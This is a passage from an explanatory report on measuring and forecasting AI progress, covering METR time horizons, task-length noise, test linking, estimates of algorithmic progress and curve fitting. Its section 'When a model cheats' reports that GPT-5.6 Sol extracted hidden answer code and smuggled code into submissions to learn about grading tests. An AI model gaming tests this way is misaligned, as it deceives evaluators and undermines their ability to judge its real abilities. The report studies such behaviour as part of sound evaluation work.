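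METR tried about ten other ways of fitting success against task length, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and smoothing methods that assume no particular formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. When METR cross-validated the fits by leaving out one task family at a time, a logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best. That curve gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

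The choice of tasks had an even larger effect on this model. About 15% of the suite is public, so a developer could have trained on it, deliberately or not. Leaving out the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, or nearly five hours, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of them, which Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR thinks the model is simply good at optimisation problems like those in RE-Bench. If so, the higher estimate is legitimate, but it still depends heavily on a few tasks.

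METR is least sure about how long the tasks take humans. It estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within about a factor of four. A task that an expert estimates at eight hours could easily take two hours or 32. The geometric mean of four human attempts would usually be within a factor of about 1.6, but few of the long tasks have any human attempts.

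Random errors of this kind make the longest tasks in the suite look longer than they are, on average. Tasks whose times are too high are more likely to end up among the longest, just as lucky students are more likely to end up among the top scorers in an exam. A model that completes a "20-hour" task may have completed one that really takes 10 hours. To estimate the effect, METR added increasing amounts of random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extended that relation back to zero error. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, but the method is itself an extrapolation, and METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. A simpler test, which treated every task over eight hours as exactly eight hours long, lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

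| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic curve | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Same steepness for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Corrected for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

All the 50% horizons in the table lie within the published interval of 5 to 66 hours, so none contradicts METR's result. But they are all below the central estimate, which forecasters usually plot. Some of the 80% horizons are higher than METR's and others are lower. In a separate re-analysis that Nguyen and Fithian cite, Jonas Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

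### Equal steps on the chart may not be equal gains

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption by replacing the straight-line relation with a flexible one:

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = α − β *f*(log₂ *t*)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, α is the AI system's ability, and *f* converts human time into difficulty. The function *f* can be nonlinear but never decreases, and it is the same for every system. A second version also gives each task its own difficulty, estimated from the results of all the AI systems. Difficulty then follows *f* on average, but individual tasks and whole task families can be harder or easier than their length implies.

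Both versions produce the flat region between 2 and 30 minutes that makes a tenfold step there easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. As an invented example, suppose each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.5 outside the flat region and by only 0.05 inside it. A system with a 3-minute horizon would then succeed at 46% of 30-minute tasks, almost as often as a system with a 30-minute horizon. But a system with a 30-minute horizon would succeed at only 16% of five-hour tasks.

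Flatness also makes the horizon imprecise. When 4-minute and 15-minute tasks are about equally hard, a tiny difference in ability moves the 50% point from 4 minutes to 15.

To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian used fivefold cross-validation on the task families and scored the predictions in 12 ways, one for each combination of four accuracy measures and three task weightings. Both of their models beat the logistic curve with shared steepness on all 12 scores, and that curve had itself beaten METR's standard curve on 11. However, the 12 scores overlap heavily, and for most individual AI systems the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

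Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. Some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the three curves nearly coincide. The flat region therefore gives little reason to doubt the latest points on the chart, but it makes the early ones less reliable, including the two versions of GPT-4 that have the most influence on the trend since 2023.

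METR's chart may be a good record of ability on this suite, even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of ability (α) to fit on the chart, the values almost matched METR's horizons (R² of 0.996), and did so more closely than the horizons from the same model. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that *f* could turn flat or steep again for tasks longer than a day, where there are hardly any data. A forecaster who extends the line to a horizon of one month assumes that it will stay straight.

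### Independent noise and errors that tilt the line

Suppose each model's log horizon contains an error *e*ᵢ. With the same notation as for the influence of single models, the errors change the fitted slope by

Σ (*t*ᵢ − *t̄*) *e*ᵢ / *S*

If the errors are independent of one another and of the date, they tend to cancel in the fitted slope, and they cancel better as the number of models grows. An error that is the same for every model does not change the slope. But if the error increases by a fixed amount each month, the monthly slope is wrong by that amount, however many models there are.

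The table below shows five invented models, released six months apart, whose true horizons double every six months. In the first case, each measured horizon is too high or too low by a factor of 1.4, with no pattern to the direction. In the second, every measured horizon is too high by a factor of 1.5. In the third, the first model's measured horizon is correct and the overestimate grows by 10% with each new model.

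| Release | True horizon | Random errors | Constant error | Growing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 30 min | 42 min | 45 min | 30 min |
| Month 6 | 1 h | 1 h 24 min | 1 h 30 min | 1 h 6 min |
| Month 12 | 2 h | 1 h 26 min | 3 h | 2 h 25 min |
| Month 18 | 4 h | 2 h 51 min | 6 h | 5 h 19 min |
| Month 24 | 8 h | 11 h 12 min | 12 h | 11 h 43 min |
| Fitted doubling time | 6.0 months | 6.6 months | 6.0 months | 5.3 months |
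| Time from month 24 to a 167-hour horizon | 26 months | 30 months | 23 months | 20 months |

With only five models, the random errors are about as harmful as the growing one. They could equally well have shortened the doubling time, and the forecaster could tell from the scatter around the line that the fit was uncertain. With the growing error, all five points lie exactly on a straight line, so the standard error of the slope is zero even though the forecast is six months too early. With 20 models over the same two years, the typical effect of the random errors would fall by about 40%, but the growing error would still give a doubling time of 5.3 months.

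Several errors in METR's data are larger for newer models. The regularisation mistake raised the newest models' horizons most. Task lengths are measured with independent errors, but every model attempts the same tasks, and the resulting overestimate affects only models whose horizons are close to the longest tasks in the suite. METR's correction for this overestimate made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5.

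The same error distorts a short series more than a long one. Time horizons doubled about 7.5 times between GPT-4 (4 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours). Reducing only the last figure to 7 hours 38 minutes removes 0.65 of a doubling, or 9% of the growth. If the series starts instead at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of an hour in early 2025, the same correction removes 18%. METR reports that independent errors in human times hardly affected its long-run trend, but that a systematic error in the lengths of long tasks could have led it to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. A forecaster who fits only recent models to capture an acceleration is therefore more exposed to such errors.

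### When a model cheats

A success rate also depends on what counts as a success. METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite in June and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to grade it.

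METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The lowest and highest values are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is nearly six years of full-time work. It is so high because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

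Each way of scoring a cheating attempt has a drawback. Counting it as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving it out removes tasks selectively. METR considered none of the three resulting estimates robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That is a sensible way to assess one model, but because the conclusion relies partly on the trend, a forecaster cannot use it as independent evidence for the trend.

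Cheating could also bias the trend. If newer models cheat more often, METR's standard rule for detected cheating lowers the latest points relative to earlier ones, while undetected cheating raises them. The direction of the error therefore depends partly on how much of the newer models' cheating METR catches using language models, keyword searches and human reviewers.

Longer tasks can relieve the shortage of data at the top of the range, but they bring other problems. METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September on five tasks, too few to fit a curve of success against task length. In the larger November update by Kinniment and colleagues, some tasks call for judgement, so people had to mark them. Newsroom America reports that one of these tasks was to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Scores on such tasks depend on the marker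 as well as the model.

### Linking old and new versions of a test

Whenever METR changes its task set, forecasters need to know how values from the old and new versions compare. Testing specialists call this linking, and they usually do it by giving both versions to the same group of test-takers and fitting a relation between the two sets of scores.

The software that runs the tests can also affect the measured horizon. When METR expanded its task suite, it also switched to a new testing framework, and it ran five models on the old tasks in both frameworks. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. These differences are within METR's intervals, and METR attributes most of the overall change in its estimates to the new tasks and to chance.

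Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a single-author preprint, examined the link between METR's two suites. He used the seven systems that had horizons on both and fitted

log₂(new horizon) = *a* + *b* × log₂(old horizon)

If *b* is 1, every new horizon is the same multiple of the old one, and both suites give the same doubling time. Costa found a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so one doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Dividing the old doubling time since 2023, 165 days, by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 that METR found on the new suite. The change of test therefore accounts for most of the apparent speed-up between the two estimates. We cannot tell from this link which suite is closer to the truth, only that the gap between them widens by about 15% with each doubling of the horizon, which is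 more than the growing error in the invented example.

Seven systems are a small sample for such a conclusion. The same calculation on the seven systems in METR's January table gives a slope of 1.26, which differs from Costa's result perhaps because Costa used figures from after the March correction. Without the two versions of GPT-4, the slope falls to 1.03, although the interval is very wide with only five systems. Nearly all the evidence for a tilt therefore comes from two systems with horizons of a few minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time is a poor guide to difficulty in that range.

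Costa calculated that a link with this much noise could reliably distinguish a slope from 1 only if the two differed by about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems, unless the test-makers chose them to cover the full range of horizons. He also points out that his method treats the old horizons as exact. Random error in them would usually lower the estimated slope, so the true slope could be higher.

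The result of linking two tests can also depend on the scale used for their scores. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The slope of the link was 1.31 with plain percentages, 0.98 with log-odds and 1.98 with logarithms. Depending on the scale, a forecaster could conclude that MMLU-Pro stretches the differences between systems or leaves them unchanged. Log-odds suit percentages better than logarithms do because they account for the limits of both 0% and 100%. But the two tests also differ in content, so Costa treats this comparison only as a stress test.

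Forecasting capability from training compute requires measurements of both for the same systems, and few systems have both. Costa collected records of 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Of these, 43 had a training compute estimate and 26 had a METR horizon, but only seven had both. All 35 systems with openly available weights had compute estimates, but none had a horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed system released in 2026. The list is incomplete, since Costa chose the systems partly for this analysis.

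In the same collection, 52 of the 71 main quantitative records (73%) came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. This share partly reflects what Costa chose to collect, but the 52 values are not independent checks on AI progress, because they share tasks, human times and a fitting method. If METR's human times for long tasks are too high, every horizon that depends on those tasks is too high. Costa found no second long-running programme that overlaps enough with METR's to measure this bias.

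## Estimating algorithmic progress, which is not directly observed

METR can rerun a model on its tasks, but no comparable test shows how efficiently a developer trained it. Researchers therefore estimate how much models would have improved with more compute and data alone, and attribute the rest of the improvement to better algorithms. Economists measure productivity growth in the same way, as the growth in output that more labour and capital do not explain, and call it the Solow residual.

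An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out the simplest version:

capability = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

Here capability is measured by an index that would rise in proportion to compute if algorithms never changed. If the index rises 15-fold in a year while compute rises fivefold, algorithmic progress is estimated as threefold. But that estimate also includes anything else that raised the index relative to compute, such as better training data or an underestimate of the newer models' compute.

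### A scaling law that includes time

Most later work starts from the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's performance from its size and its training data:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

The loss *L* measures how badly the model predicts the next word of a text. *N* is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), *D* is the amount of training text, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants.

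This equation has no place for better algorithms. Ho and colleagues added them by replacing *N* and *D* with effective values that grow exponentially with the publication date *Y*:

*N*_eff = *N* × exp[*g*_N (*Y* − *Y*₀)] and *D*_eff = *D* × exp[*g*_D (*Y* − *Y*₀)]

A newer model then performs like an older one with more parameters and more data. Since training compute is approximately 6*ND*, **effective compute** is 6 × *N*_eff × *D*_eff, which equals physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since the reference year *Y*₀. A run of 10^24 FLOP with methods four times as efficient as those of *Y*₀ has an effective compute of 4×10^24 FLOP. The growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency add, so if developers halve the parameters they need every 24 months and the data they need every 12, effective compute doubles every 8 months even when physical compute stays the same.

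Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. About 231 had all the information needed to fit the equation, and the main analysis used at most three models per paper, which excluded about 50 more. They fitted about 90 versions of the equation. Some let efficiency improve only for parameters or only for data, some had separate constants for each text collection, and some let the exponents α and β change over time. They compared the versions by cross-validation, leaving out one language model at a time.

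In the preferred version, effective compute doubles every 8.4 months at fixed physical compute (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is growth of 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.4x). If physical compute also grows 5x a year, effective compute would grow about 13x a year.

The interval depends heavily on the choice of version. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten versions with the best predictions, the central estimate hardly moved (7.8 months), but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. The upper limit on yearly progress rises from 6.4x to 256x. A 2026 review of such estimates in Epoch AI's newsletter gives an interval of 1.5x to 64x for the same study, based on updated data.

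Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues treated this figure with caution because no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. They also could not separate better algorithms from better training data, so their estimate includes both. For that reason, the review uses the term "software progress".

### Estimates from 1.1x to 300x a year

Epoch AI's review includes estimates of algorithmic progress in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Together, the error bars on these estimates run from about 1.1x to 300x a year. Two estimates from 2025 show how researchers arrive at such different numbers.

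Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the ECI and related each model's capability score *C* to its training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

The slope *k* is the return to compute, and *b* is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). Across three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four models, *k* averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the estimate is exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year. The intervals for the three families together span 1x to 50x.

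A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimated a much higher rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several capability levels, the researcher selected the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median slope was a 16x reduction in compute per year. A weighted average, with weights the researcher chose by judgement, was 60x.

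| Quantity | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute for a fixed loss, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.4x (95%) |
| Training compute for a fixed capability score, most capable models | 6x | 1x to 50x (95% intervals of three families) |
| Least training compute that reaches a past capability level, 2023 to 2025 | 16x or 60x | 2x to 200x (80%, forecast for the next year, centred on 20x) |
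| All training, best guess of the 2026 review's author | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different quantities. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, while the higher ones include some post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. The review estimates that early reasoning models brought a gain of roughly 10x on some benchmarks, and a fit to pre-training losses would not capture any of that gain.

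MIRI's figure also measures catch-up, or how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because a small model can learn from the outputs of a larger one, a process called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example in Epoch AI's review, kept 97% of its larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. This apparent 33-fold gain in efficiency arises only because the calculation excludes the compute used to train the larger model. A catch-up rate is suitable for forecasting when a smaller company could match today's best model, but it is too high for forecasting what next year's largest training run will achieve.

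Much of the remaining disagreement between estimates is noise. MIRI's 16x and 60x come from the same set of fitted lines and differ only in how the researcher averaged them. In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, two LLaMA families give 4x and 5x a year, while the third, LLaMA 3.1, gives 20x. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. When they instead measured how fast compute fell within each of ten overlapping capability ranges, they got rates from 2x to 400x.

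A trend fitted to only a few models can imply an absurd rate of progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to 5^12, or 244 million-fold, a year. The choice of performance level can also produce absurd rates. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed to classify images with 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, or 2.9x a year. At 88% accuracy, close to the record at the time, it halved every 0.67 months, which would be about 250,000x a year.

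Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three well-known figures of about 3x to 4x a year describe largely different things. Ho and colleagues estimated pre-training efficiency. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed 4x for a mixture that seems to include running models more efficiently on the hardware. Another study measured how fast the cost of using a finished model falls at constant quality.

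### Compute and time rise together

Frontier developers have increased their training compute and improved their algorithms over the same years. When two causes always grow together, which statisticians call collinearity, we cannot tell from the data how much each contributed.

The *Rosetta Stone* paper estimates that frontier capability rises by 0.55 points a year on its scale. If compute grows by exactly 5x a year over the same period, compute growth accounts for *k* × ln 5 points of that annual rise, and algorithmic progress accounts for the rest.

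| Assumed *k* | Rise from compute | Rise from algorithms | Implied algorithmic progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 20x |
| 0.168 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 5x |
| 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 2.4x |
| 0.34 | 0.55 | 0 | none |

All four rows fit the frontier trend equally well. A higher *k* lowers the estimate of algorithmic progress in two ways. It leaves less of the rise to attribute to algorithms, and it makes each remaining point equivalent to less compute.

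The first three values of *k* are estimated from data. LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12, the three families average 0.168, and a single line fitted through all models with known compute gives 0.22. The paper's results for these values are 20x, 6x and 2.7x, close to those in the table. Uncertainty about the return to compute therefore explains most of the range.

To estimate that return, researchers need models that differ in compute but not in algorithms. Ho and colleagues relied on the variety of model sizes in their data, but acknowledged that compute and algorithms were still correlated enough to make their contributions hard to separate. The *Rosetta Stone* paper uses the LLaMA families to address this problem. Meta trained the models within each family with the same methods and data, so differences in their scores should come from compute.

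This is a good answer in principle, but it avoids collinearity by relying on only twelve models from one company. Using more models brings the collinearity back. The line through all models ignores release dates, so it counts some of the gains from better algorithms as gains from compute, and the resulting estimate of 2.7x a year is probably too low. When Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated the effects of compute and time together by least squares, they got 20x, with an interval from 7x to 40x, which excludes 2.7x.

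### Better algorithms may go to larger or smaller runs

Comparing large and small models from the same year avoids collinearity, but it works only if their algorithms are equally good. The 2024 equation assumes they are, because it makes efficiency depend only on the date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the quality of algorithms differs between companies in the same year, and that companies take this quality into account when choosing the size of their training runs.

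Suppose a model's score rises by one point whenever its effective compute rises tenfold. Over two years, every company's compute and algorithmic efficiency each rise tenfold, so scores rise by two points. To find out how much of the increase came from compute, a researcher compares a large company with a small one that uses a hundredth as much compute in the same year.

| Company with better algorithms | Score gap | Inferred gain per tenfold compute | Inferred algorithmic progress |
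|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 points | 1 point | 3.2x a year (correct) |
| Large company, 10x more efficient | 3 points | 1.5 points | 1.5x a year |
| Small company, 10x more efficient | 1 point | 0.5 points | 32x a year |

In the second row, the researcher overrates compute and attributes 1.5 of the two points to it. The remaining half point is worth only a third of an order of magnitude, or 2.2x over two years. In the third row, the researcher attributes half a point to compute, and the other 1.5 points seem to be worth three orders of magnitude.

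Whitfill considers it plausible that better algorithms go with either larger or smaller data sets. The companies with the most data may also have the best engineers, but a company with better algorithms may already lead with a modest amount of data and have no reason to use more. He simulated the effect using the actual dates and data sizes from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when better algorithms tended to go with larger data sets (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% with the opposite correlation. He warns against taking the exact estimates seriously, since they depend on how much he assumed companies differ.

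One comparison suggests that the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues is too high. They estimated the exponent on data (β) at about 0.04, but it was about 0.37 in experiments that held the algorithm fixed. They divide by this exponent to get the logarithmic rate of progress, so that rate could be about nine times too high. If that factor applied to the whole estimate, the doubling time would rise from 8.4 months to more than six years, and progress would fall from 2.7x a year to about 1.12x.

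Ho and colleagues had attributed the low exponent to the scale of the models in their data, and Whitfill agrees that many things other than selection could explain it. Epoch AI's review, whose author also worked on the 2024 paper, concedes that the objection may be devastating for that estimate. The review still considers progress of several times a year likely, because different methods and individual comparisons support it. For example, the open model gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU than GPT-3 did with the same training compute, which implies progress of 2x to 5x a year.

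Nearly all the methods use observational data and share the selection problem, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. If that isn't possible, researchers could look for something that changes how much compute a company uses without affecting its algorithms, perhaps an unexpected delay in chip deliveries.

### Some innovations help only at large scale

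Experiments avoid both problems but have so far been small. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the period and measured how much compute each one saved. Most innovations cut compute by less than half. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older type of language model, gave a 7.9x gain, compared with the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for untested innovations, such as better data, raised the total to about 76x, far below 22,000x.

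Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to scale. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters. Reducible loss fell with compute *F* in proportion to *F*^−0.093 for Transformers and *F*^−0.067 for LSTMs, so the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Reverting four later improvements to the Transformer barely changed its exponent.

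A measured gain in efficiency can then come from compute alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with a deliberately extreme equation:

capability = min(algorithmic efficiency, training compute) × training compute

Suppose efficiency stays at 100 while compute rises from 10 to 100. Capability rises from 10 × 10 = 100 to 100 × 100 = 10,000. A researcher who divides capability by compute, as in the simple version, would conclude that efficiency rose from 10 to 100, although the algorithms did not change.

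The estimated rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the choice of reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the model for each word, with steadily growing compute. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but the growth rate is zero relative to ordinary Transformers because they are always twice as efficient as those.

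Extrapolating the experiments to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the compute of a notable model in 2023, implies a total gain of 3,360x since 2012. The switch to an early Transformer contributes a factor of 352, and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data contributes a factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues had estimated the Transformer's contribution at only 7.2x, about a fifth of all algorithmic progress.

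Gundlach and colleagues compare their total with 22,000x and find a gap of 6.5x. But the 22,000x figure covers only the years from 2014. At 8.4 months per doubling, progress from 2012 to 2023 would be about 54,000x, and the gap would be 16x. Improvements in data quality could account for some of the gap, since their total excludes them.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the experimental evidence against the simple equation conclusive, which seems too strong. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% moves the total from 3,360x to 485x or 35,860x. The experiments show that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale over the range tested, but they provide little evidence of its size at the frontier.

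The researchers who made these estimates largely accept the point. Ho and colleagues had already warned that their extrapolation ignored scale, and the versions of their equation with changing exponents fitted about as well as the one they preferred. Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed that progress was the same at every scale because they had too few models to test that assumption. In its review, Epoch AI accepts scale as part of the explanation but gives at least as much weight to better data. It notes that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and gains from scale alone cannot explain that improvement.

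A comparison at small scale fits both explanations. Nanochat, a recent model, matches GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes about 6x of the 600x saving to cheaper hardware. The remaining 100x works out to 1.9x a year, and the post's rough guess is that better data contributed 8x of the 100x.

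If scale does matter, a forecaster who changes the growth rate of compute must also change the rate of algorithmic progress. The figure of 63% a year relative to LSTMs assumes that compute grows 4.1x a year. If compute grew 2x a year instead, the same scaling relation would give 27%, and a forecaster who kept the 63% would overstate effective compute after five years by a factor of 3.5. With constant compute, this source of growth would disappear. This matters most for forecasts of takeoff, which use past algorithmic progress to estimate the returns to research and often assume that training compute stays fixed.

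## Choosing the shape of the curve

A forecaster has to choose a functional form, the mathematical shape of the trend. Most published forecasts assume an exponential, but other shapes fit the same short data series about as well and give very different dates.

### Six curves for one series

In an invented series, the time horizon is 4 minutes at the start, 32 minutes after 18 months and 12 hours after three years. The horizon doubles three times in the first half and four and a half times in the second. In the table, *h* is the horizon, *y* is its base-2 logarithm and *t* is the number of years since the first measurement. The other letters are constants that the fit determines. The last three columns give each curve's forecasts for different times after the last measurement.

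| Shape | Formula | 6 months | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *bt* | 24 h | 57 h | 1,800 h |
| Piecewise exponential | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *c* × max(0, *t* − τ) | 34 h | 97 h | 6,200 h |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *bt*^*p* | 39 h | 134 h | 29,000 h |
| Quadratic in the logarithm | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | 43 h | 172 h | 140,000 h |
| Hyperbolic | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t** − *t*) | 50 h | 273 h | 72 million h |
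| Logistic, with a 24-hour ceiling | *h* = *K*/[1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*))] | 19 h | 22 h | 24 h |

The exponential has a constant doubling time. In this example it is 4.8 months, and the curve is within a factor of 1.4 of all three points. The piecewise exponential changes its growth rate at a date τ, called a structural break. Here the doubling time drops from six months to four after the second measurement.

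Extending the later segment assumes that the trend will not break again. But *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, predicts that growth will return to a slower pace once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute, in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the fast growth since 2024 to a rapid expansion of this kind of training, in which models practise tasks and a program rewards their successes.

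The next three curves are superexponential, so their doubling times keep getting shorter. Under the quadratic, the doubling time falls from 3.4 months at the last measurement to 2.2 months three years later. Under the power law, the doubling time shortens if *p* is above 1 (here it is 1.3) and lengthens if *p* is below 1, but the result depends on the date from which the forecaster counts time. The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at the date *t**, here six years after the last measurement. A curve also reaches infinity at a finite date if each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before.

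The logistic curve levels off at a ceiling *K*. On a logarithmic chart it only flattens, so it cannot match a series that steepens. The logistic curve in the table passes through the last two points but gives 44 seconds instead of 4 minutes for the first point. A forecaster can apply the logistic shape to *y* instead of *h*, which allows growth to speed up before it levels off.

Four of the curves pass exactly through all three points: the piecewise exponential, the power law, the quadratic and the hyperbolic. Six months after the last measurement, their forecasts differ by a factor of 1.5, less than the uncertainty in a typical horizon estimate. After three years they differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

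### Why an early logistic curve looks exponential

Far below its ceiling, a logistic curve grows almost exactly like an exponential. Write *x* for *r*(*t* − *m*). The logistic curve is then at the fraction *f* = e^*x*/(1 + e^*x*) of its ceiling, while the exponential that matches its early growth is at e^*x*. Dividing one by the other gives

1/(1 + e^*x*) = 1 − *f*

At 10% of the ceiling, the logistic curve is only 10% below the exponential. Its growth rate falls by the same proportion, from *r* to *r*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the fraction of the ceiling reached. The table shows both effects for a horizon that initially doubles every four months.

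| Fraction of ceiling | Exponential divided by logistic | Current doubling time | Time relative to half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 4.2 months | 17 months before |
| 10% | 1.11 | 4.4 months | 13 months before |
| 25% | 1.33 | 5.3 months | 6 months before |
| 50% | 2 | 8 months | – |
| 75% | 4 | 16 months | 6 months after |
| 90% | 10 | 40 months | 13 months after |

If each measurement could be wrong by a factor of two, an exponential and a curve with a ceiling become distinguishable only when the horizon nears half the ceiling. By then, the horizon can double just once more. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is compatible with a ceiling of one working month, because the matching exponential would be only 8% higher at 12 hours.

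More models help if their errors are independent. Averaging ten such models would reduce the error to a factor of about 1.25, the same size as the gap at a fifth of the ceiling. But METR measures its models against the same tasks and human completion times, so averaging leaves much of the error in place. A forecaster also has to estimate the exponential from the same data, so the fitted line will tilt and hide part of the gap.

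### A predicted plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that a plateau fits METR's data at least as well as continued exponential growth. METR had tried a logistic curve, and its inflection point, where growth in hours per year peaks, was far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), and found an inflection point of 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

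The two results differ partly because the fits penalise different errors. METR minimised squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised them in the horizon itself. In their fit, a 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162-minute horizon adds about 260 squared minutes to the total being minimised, while a tenfold overestimate of GPT-2's horizon of roughly two seconds adds about 0.1. Their curve therefore follows the newest models closely and can miss the early ones with almost no penalty, although the early models provide much of the evidence for long-run exponential growth.

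They also propose a model with two components, in which *b* is the capability of the base model and *r* is the contribution of reasoning:

*h* = γ₁ × *b*(*t*) × [1 + γ₂ *r*(*t*)]

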